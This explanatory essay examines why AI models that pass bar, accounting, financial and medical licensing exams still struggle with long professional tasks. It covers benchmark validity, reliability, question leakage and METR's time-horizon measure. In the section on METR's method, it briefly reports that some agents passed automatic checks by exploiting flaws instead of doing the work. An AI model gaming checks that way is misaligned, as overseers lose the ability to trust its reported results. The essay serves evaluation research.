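# Why AI systems that pass professional exams still fail at sustained professional work

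## Exams, benchmarks and AI agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023 researchers have given these models the exams that people take to enter law, medicine, accounting and finance, and the models have passed many of them. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and several other models passed mock exams at all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst programme, a qualification for investment professionals.

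In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published results from testing six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that "None met our employee standard". The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. These two are newer and stronger than the models that passed the exams, so the models' age cannot explain the conflict between these results and the exam results.

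The explanation has to lie in the difference between what exams and jobs demand. This difference matters to AI developers and legislators as well as employers, because some laws and developers' safety policies take effect once a model reaches a given level of ability, and somebody has to decide which kind of test shows that it has.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

On its own, a language model takes in text (often images too) and produces text. That is enough to answer an exam question in a single exchange, once someone has pasted the question in. Repairing a computer program or chasing an unpaid invoice also requires opening files or sending emails, which the model has no way to do by itself.

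A scaffold is ordinary software that runs a model in a loop so that it can act on a computer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) describes a basic scaffold from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The model reads the task, writes out some reasoning and then writes a single command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, including any error messages. The model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Along the way, the scaffold trims the record of earlier steps because a model can take in only so much text at once.

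METR also has a more elaborate scaffold. At each step, it prompts the model for six candidate commands, three that follow a plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each candidate twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the best average. The same model can behave differently in the two scaffolds, so a result from such a test reflects both the model and its scaffold.

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools, until it stops or someone stops it. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill out online forms, update customer records, research a question online, and install and test software. An agent can fail in ways that a chatbot answering one question cannot. A wrong command may delete a file, and a misreading at the third step may affect the thirty steps after it.

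### How an exam question differs from a job

The US bar exam, which law graduates in most states must pass before they can practise, is a good example. A new version ran in July 2026 alongside the old one. The two use different scales, and *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops the exam, therefore warns against comparing scores between them. The new version takes nine hours over a day and a half, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025). Just under half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions, which NCBE expects to take examinees about 1.8 minutes each. A contract question might describe a seller who offers goods at a price and a buyer who writes back "agreed" but adds a term. The examinee then picks the one correct statement out of four about whether a contract exists.

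A lawyer two years out of law school might have a month to negotiate a contract for her client, a small software firm, to supply a hospital group for three years. Much of the law she needs is also in the exam question, but the two tasks have very little else in common.

The most obvious difference is length. At 167 working hours, METR's figure for a month, the negotiation is more than 5,000 times as long as the question. But length alone is a poor measure of the difficulty. The exam is also long, but it is a series of short tasks, and NCBE writes the multiple-choice questions so that no answer depends on any other. In the negotiation, what the lawyer learns in the first week determines what she should ask for in the third.

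The lawyer also starts without most of the facts. The exam question states everything that bears on the answer. Even the performance tasks, the exam's longest items at about an hour each, come with a case file and a small library of legal sources. Nobody hands the lawyer a file saying that the sales director has already promised a delivery date by telephone, or that an uncapped liability clause nearly ruined the client four years ago. Such context makes a large difference. Kwa and colleagues had skilled outside contractors fix small problems in METR's own code, and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the problems compared, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

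Professional work also involves other people. A hospital's lawyer may bargain, a client may have second thoughts, and the finance director who must approve a price may be on holiday. NCBE lists negotiation among the skills the bar exam tests, but examinees show it by choosing options and writing answers on a laptop, with no opponent to respond. Tests built for AI agents often lack this interaction too. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) observes that none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth exchange with a human, whereas most work that lasts for months requires collaboration.

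The goal is also unclear. "Get it signed, but don't give too much away" is a normal instruction from a client, and it leaves the lawyer to work out how to trade price against protection from liability. Kwa and colleagues count this uncertainty as a distinct property of tasks. Whoever does the work does not know exactly how it will be judged, and that affects what to do next. The researchers distinguish this from a related trap, in which a result meets every stated condition but does not serve the purpose behind those conditions, such as a signed contract that the software firm cannot perform.

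Professional work also has no answer key. On the bar exam, two graders mark each written response against a detailed rubric. A lawyer negotiating a contract with a hospital may learn whether her liability clause was any good only when a dispute arises, which could be years later or never. Even if the hospital drops a demand, she cannot reliably tell whether her argument worked or the hospital's budget changed.

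In sustained work, the consequences of earlier decisions also carry over. A wrong exam answer loses a point or two and doesn't affect the next question, but a concession that the lawyer makes by email on the fourth day is very hard to take back on the twentieth. Kwa and colleagues classify a task as having "irreversible mistakes" if a fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a one-in-five chance, in the first half of the work, of permanently lowering the best result still achievable. The situation can also change while the lawyer does nothing, because a rival supplier can make an offer.

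METR calls such features "messiness," and its researchers rate tasks on sixteen of them. These features make the work harder for people too, and only experiments can show whether a given one hurts AI agents' performance more than people's.

### What a score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, since every model faces the same tasks. A bar exam becomes a benchmark when someone gives it to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is at work. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could not do rather than by what people can do. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test, much as schools do with pupils. This last problem is hard to avoid because, as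 METR points out, any task that a computer can grade automatically can also be used for training, and AI companies train on such tasks extensively.

How a test is scored matters as much as the tasks it contains. The bar exam gives partial credit for written answers, and a candidate can miss many points and still pass. Professional work is seldom judged that way. Hong and colleagues count a task as failed if the AI meets most but not all of the rubric, because a manager would send the result back. When two thirds of a contract's clauses are in order, more than a third of the work may remain, especially if the other clauses are the hard ones.

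To judge whether a score is good, researchers need a human baseline, meaning how long people took on the same task or how well they did it. For many of its tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, puts them in the same computer environment as the agents, records their screens and pays bonuses for success and speed. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the average. In January 2026 most of the longer tasks still had no such timings, and METR relied on estimates of their length. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of people matters even more. The repair that took 5 minutes or 81, depending on who did it, has two baselines, and an agent that needed half an hour would be much slower than the first but faster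 than the second.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task or a similar one. It is hard to judge from an average success rate. Suppose two agents each review the same hundred contracts many times, and each gets half of the reviews right. The first always succeeds on the fifty routine contracts and always fails on the fifty complicated ones. The second has an even chance of success on every contract each time. A law firm could use the first agent by sending it only routine contracts, but it could do little with the second without checking all of its work.

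Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across all tasks. The first agent scores 1, because *p* is always 1 or 0. The second scores 0. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64.

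Consistency is one of four properties that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are robustness, predictability and safety. A robust agent copes equally well when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a tool briefly stops responding. A predictable agent's stated confidence matches its record, so users know when to check its work. Safety, which they define narrowly, is about how much damage a failure does. They argue that none of these properties follows from ability, so a very capable system can be erratic and a modest one can be dependable within its limits.

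The reliability required depends on the work. METR suggests that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failure is serious and errors are hard to spot. Most of the month's negotiation would plausibly qualify. Rates that high are hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring performance at 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

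The underlying issue is construct validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Claiming that a bar exam score measures fitness to run a negotiation goes much further than claiming that it measures legal knowledge, and needs its own evidence. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading" when construct validity is low. Validity also depends on who takes the test. NCBE designed the bar exam for law school graduates, who have many abilities that the exam does not need to check.

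### What each kind of evidence can show

A licensing exam has a ready-made pass mark, which makes the result easy to understand. It can show that a model knows a field's rules and can apply them to facts that someone else has gathered, but it tests almost none of the six differences above.

In task-length studies, researchers time human experts on many tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. That length is the model's time horizon. The method puts very weak and very strong models on one scale, which makes it well suited to showing how fast models improve. METR cautions that the time horizon describes how much human labour a model can replace at that success rate, not how long an agent can run unattended. It also does not mean that a model can be trusted with every shorter task.

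Tests on commissioned projects come closer to the market. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on a real freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. This can show whether a client would accept the product, but someone has already written the brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. In the negotiation, such a test might cover marking up the hospital's first draft, but it would not cover deciding, a fortnight later, which of those changes to give up.

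A simulated job can show whether an AI agent stays on course and recovers from its own errors. Researchers put the agent in charge of, say, an artificial business for weeks or months of simulated time and let the effects of its decisions accumulate. The method's weakness is that simulated customers and colleagues may be more patient or more gullible than real ones.

In controlled studies, researchers randomly assign real tasks to be done with or without AI and measure the uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI. Random assignment makes these studies the best evidence on cause and effect. They also count the hours people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking output, which benchmarks leave out. However, they measure a person and an AI together rather than the AI alone, and they take months, so the models are often out of date by publication.

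When an organisation tests AI on its own past work, the people judging the results know exactly what they would accept from a colleague. In an early trial at Epoch AI, a researcher chose three tasks that staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to complete each one. He noted that he could have done much more to improve their performance. Improving performance through better prompts, tools or budgets is called elicitation, and a failure after little of it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The samples are also small and come from a single workplace.

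Deployment involves real clients, real money and lasting mistakes, which the tests leave out. But it is usually hard to calculate a failure rate from deployment, because the total number of tasks is unknown. A contract that an AI drafted badly may end up in court and in the newspapers, while nobody counts the ones it drafted well. Firms also choose which work to give to AI, so that work may not be representative of the profession.

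## What passing a licensing exam shows

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored near the bottom. GPT-4 took the older version of the US exam, which is half multiple choice and half written. It scored 297 or 298 out of 400, depending on the source. That was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction (Tech Brew, 2024).

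Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the 10% figure. OpenAI's technical report gave none, and the exam's developer publishes no percentiles. The figure roughly matches a chart for the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam, but most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower. ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reports that repeaters were still 71% of the people who took the exam in February 2026. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, using official averages and pass rates to estimate how their scores were spread.

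| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez considers the written part closer to what lawyers do, and on it GPT-4 beat only about 15% of the people who had passed. That figure may be too high, because the lawyers who marked its essays had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and they compared its answers with sample answers whose scores are unknown. The multiple-choice result is better supported, because Martínez repeated that part fifty times and got an average of 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original test. The original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar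 or so-so?*, but neither side disputes that the score was a pass.

### The exam record since 2023

AI's results in accounting also improved within months. *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot*, by Wood, Lawson and Street, found that in January 2023 ChatGPT answered 56.5% of 28,085 accounting questions correctly and did worse than students. By May, GPT-4 had passed four professional accounting exams with an average of 85.1%, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT4 Passes the CPA Exam, But It's Not Yet an Accountant* (2023). The result depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions. NYSSCPA, New York State's society of accountants, reports that in one run ChatGPT averaged 74.4% on the exam for certified public accountants, 0.6 points short of a pass. When the researchers first showed it ten accounting questions and had it work in steps, it averaged 84.3%.

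AI systems took longer to pass the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. According to *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, GPT-4 passed the first level in 2023 but failed the second. By December 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 97.6% on mock exams for the first level, and GPT-5 had scored 94.3% on the second. The models were weakest in ethics, where even the best still got roughly a fifth of the second-level questions wrong.

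*Performance stability despite iteration* cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% on the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.1% and GPT-4o scored 90.4%, while medical students averaged 59.3%. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's medical licensing exam, and that none of them chose an answer the examiners class as taboo. Models lead people by less on some specialist exams. On a Polish cardiology exam from 2025, ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2% and the 153 physicians who sat it averaged 72.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*.

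By late 2026, even small models pass licensing exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and all fourteen passed. The pass mark is about 60%, and human experts score 87%. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top score of 94.7%, and Qwen 3.5 9B, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 91.9%. On the bar exam's multiple-choice section, Descrybe (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions, whereas GPT-4 had missed about a quarter. Descrybe sells a legal AI system that competes with all three, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores.

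### Why a pass means more for a person

Employers and regulators have good reason to trust these exams when people take them. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* cites research that links passing them to better outcomes for patients. But the exams leave out most of a doctor's work. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinical practice also requires taking patients' histories, examining them physically, communicating uncertainty and making decisions with incomplete information.

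A written exam can still predict these skills because people usually learn them alongside the facts. A student who knows how to treat a blood clot in the lung has normally also worked on hospital wards, where she learned that some frightened patients leave out the symptom that matters. Professional bodies often require such experience. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) notes that a Chartered Financial Analyst needs a bachelor's degree and three years of professional work as well as the three exams. Preparation takes years, so a pass is also a sign of persistence. The exam tests only part of what candidates learn in training, but examiners can reasonably assume that the rest of the training took place.

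A language model instead acquires its knowledge from text, including textbooks, case reports, court opinions and exam guides, in quantities that nobody could read in a lifetime. It can learn the treatment for a blood clot this way without ever questioning a patient. In people, knowing the facts goes with having the other skills because of how they train for a profession, and there is no reason to expect the same connection in a model. Martínez adds that a model has absorbed so much legal text that it effectively takes the bar exam with the books open, while people take it without their books.

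Models also make mistakes that an examiner of people would be unlikely to look for. Few lawyers who passed the bar would invent a court decision, but chatbots have done so in documents that lawyers then filed in court. Multiple-choice questions cannot reveal this tendency because the examiner supplies every possible answer. A model may well have some of the skills that come with professional training, but somebody has to test for each of them.

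### Leaked questions and altered questions

A high score also may not show knowledge at all. Exam questions circulate online, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training. It may also pick up hints from the answer options.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether exam questions had leaked into training data by showing each model only the answer options, such as four possible diagnoses, and asking it to write the missing question. If a model produces the right patient and symptoms, the question was probably in its training data, although a model can sometimes infer the question from an unusual set of options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstructed question matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and the weakest model 9.3%.

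This familiarity helped, but it cannot account for most of the score. On average the models did 7.4 percentage points better on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. But each model answered between 56% and 71% of all the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them, and it both reconstructed and correctly answered at most 25.2%. Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked at questions that a company's larger model got right and its smaller model got wrong. The larger models could reconstruct a smaller share of these than of the questions as a whole, so memory is a poor explanation for their lead. Lasik and colleagues also found little sign of leaks. They estimated how much models had seen of two Polish exams, and the estimates were about as high for the 2026 edition as for the 2015 edition, although the newest questions had much less time to spread.

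Altering the questions lowers scores much more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and had twelve models write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points. The two models with special medical training lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points, which suggests that this training had partly taught them to choose between options.

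In most of their tests, Lasik and colleagues kept the answer options but altered them. In some questions they replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". In others they removed ready-made combinations, such as "statements 1 and 3 are true", and required the model to list every true statement, with no credit for a partly correct list. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored higher on the altered Polish exams because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct".

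These falls probably exaggerate the gaps in the models' knowledge. Doctors would also score lower if a partly right list earned no marks and lucky guesses were rarer. A question that asks which of four statements is true may have many good answers once the statements are removed. Both studies compare the models with their own scores on the original questions, so it is unclear how much of the fall is peculiar to AI. Lasik and colleagues also tested none of the leading commercial models. Still, both studies show that an ordinary exam score is a poor guide to how often a model will be right without a short list containing the answer, as is normal in a consultation.

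### When the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford experiment that tested models on medical problems with people as intermediaries. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

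Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, then said which health service they needed and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups had a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers accepted an answer about conditions if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

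When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

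Some of the information the models needed never reached them. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message was incomplete in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

Users also had trouble picking out the right conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users ended up listing an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models sometimes made this harder because changes in wording affected their advice, as they had affected exam scores. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar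 words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When AI models played the patients instead, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and how well they identified conditions did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

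The participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe symptoms in more or less detail. A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues say newer models may do better on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether the gains will carry over to real users. A model that asked more questions before answering could recover much of what participants left out of their first messages.

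Later work gives some reason to expect this. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 US adults who used Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some talked to a chatbot that followed a structured procedure, and others to one with minimal instructions. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the structured chatbot higher, and so did the participants. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so the improvement came from the design of the conversation, and the model's exam score would not have predicted it. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether either was better than a search engine. Preparing for an appointment is also easier than deciding whether to call an ambulance.

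The clearest success comes from users with medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students, in which those who had a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model and none of those without got the diagnosis right. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge a list of possible diagnoses, and the Oxford participants lost information at both of these steps.

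### What an exam score is still good for

A clear fail is still informative. A model that does not know which drugs are dangerous together cannot prescribe safely, however well it talks to patients. Some AI developers use knowledge tests this way, as a quick first check on whether a model might need stronger safeguards. But a fail shows much less if a different prompt or tool would have changed the result. ChatGPT failed the accounting exam with one style of prompt and passed it with another, and a model that fails from memory might pass with a search tool.

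Models that score higher on exams also tend to be better at other tasks. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, each company's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without, so the stronger exam takers were also better at writing their own answers. AI can also do well on legal questions that have no fixed answer. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a study in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and marked 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers. However, these were questions a student could ask a professor during office hours, and none required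 weeks of work for a client.

The correlation is most useful when models' scores differ widely, and the leading models' scores no longer do. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with 88.6%, only 1.5 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and to GPT-5.5 a year later, and marked both on the same curve as their students. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), o3 earned grades from A+ to B and GPT-5.5 from A+ to B+, with no clear improvement overall. Models have much more room to improve on longer legal assignments. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested 28 models on such work in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the marking criteria but fully completed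 only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 models completed none.

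## Measuring the length of task AI can finish

GPT-4 passed the bar exam in March 2023. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that would take a professional about four minutes. Law and programming are different fields, but a similar contrast led METR to develop this measure, the time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that in early 2025 models were improving fast but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR suggested that agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent can finish it, and on METR's tasks it did.

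METR's chart of each model's time horizon against its release date has become very influential. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped build support for slowing down AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. People who share the chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The chart is based on a set of software tasks, so it is limited evidence for that claim.

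### From timed experts to a success curve

METR first times skilled professionals on each task and averages the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about four people typically attempt each task, and they have about five years' relevant experience on average. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

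The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are as simple as looking up a fact. The longest in the suite that METR used for most of 2026 would take a person about 30 hours. Each task is a coherent piece of work with an automatic check at the end. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task resembles repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes another fault.

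To test the agent, METR next chooses a scaffold, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all. Staff also look for runs in which the agent got past the automatic check by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the work. Software and other AI models flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. For a model that cheats often, the horizon can depend heavily on how METR counts these runs.

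The last step is to fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, the change in the odds of success between two tasks depends only on the ratio of their lengths. Going from one minute to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

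Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR gives them less weight in the fit. Nine similar tasks together count as much as three unrelated ones.

### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that links to METR's report. Together, the two horizons determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length.

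An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so at 25 minutes *b*(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the logarithms is 2.454, so 25 minutes must double about two and a half times to reach 137. Dividing 1.386 by 2.454 gives a *b* of about 0.56. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.76.

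An eight-hour task (480 minutes) is 1.81 doublings beyond the horizon, so the formula gives it a 26% chance of success.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Because the curve falls slowly, a model can finish some tasks far longer than its horizon and fail at others much shorter. One impressive success is therefore weak evidence of what it can do regularly. METR considers a 98% success rate necessary for some work. If the curve held at rates that high, GPT-5 would reach 98% only on tasks of about one minute. METR does not publish horizons for such high success rates, but it expects them to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends.

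A 50% success rate at a given task length can also combine tasks an AI always finishes with tasks it never does. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. An AI's runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only task length mattered and every run were independent. Something other than length decides many of the outcomes, and an employer who could identify it would know which two-hour tasks to give an AI.

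### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Late in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works at METR, and the title refers to a forecast she made in January.

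By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR had removed 15 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic analysis that uses these data, counts 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

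The shortage of long tasks makes the highest estimates very imprecise. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need many tasks that it fails and many that it completes. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, different results on a handful of tasks could move the estimate by many hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

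*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the larger suite shares 155 tasks with the older one. Any fault in those tasks affects both sets of results, so the larger suite is not an independent check on the older one.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to its title, the abilities most relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended work.

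According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubled every seven months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled slightly more than four times since GPT-5, which had about a 9% chance of finishing a task of that length.

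This was faster than Cotra had expected at the start of the year. In January her middle estimate for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, well above the November figure.

For the update, METR also tested models' judgment on tasks chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

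These results fit the broader pattern that AI systems do well on tasks where a computer can check the answer and less well on other tasks. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the measurement could mislead, and the task itself includes no test of whether she has succeeded.

Even so, the result supports only limited conclusions. A near miss and a hopeless attempt both add nothing to a count of useful designs, so the count could stay at zero while models improve a good deal, then rise quickly. Two kinds of task are also too few to represent judgment in general, and METR's staff may have higher standards than most employers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

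### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The time horizon uses the time a task takes people as a measure of how hard it is for AI. METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty partly from which AIs had solved it, and used the data to determine how difficulty rises with human time. They then fitted their models to most of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. On average, their predictions were better than those of a METR-style formula on all twelve measures of accuracy.

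Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, hardly any harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4's four-minute horizon falls in this flat stretch, where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the horizon. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals.

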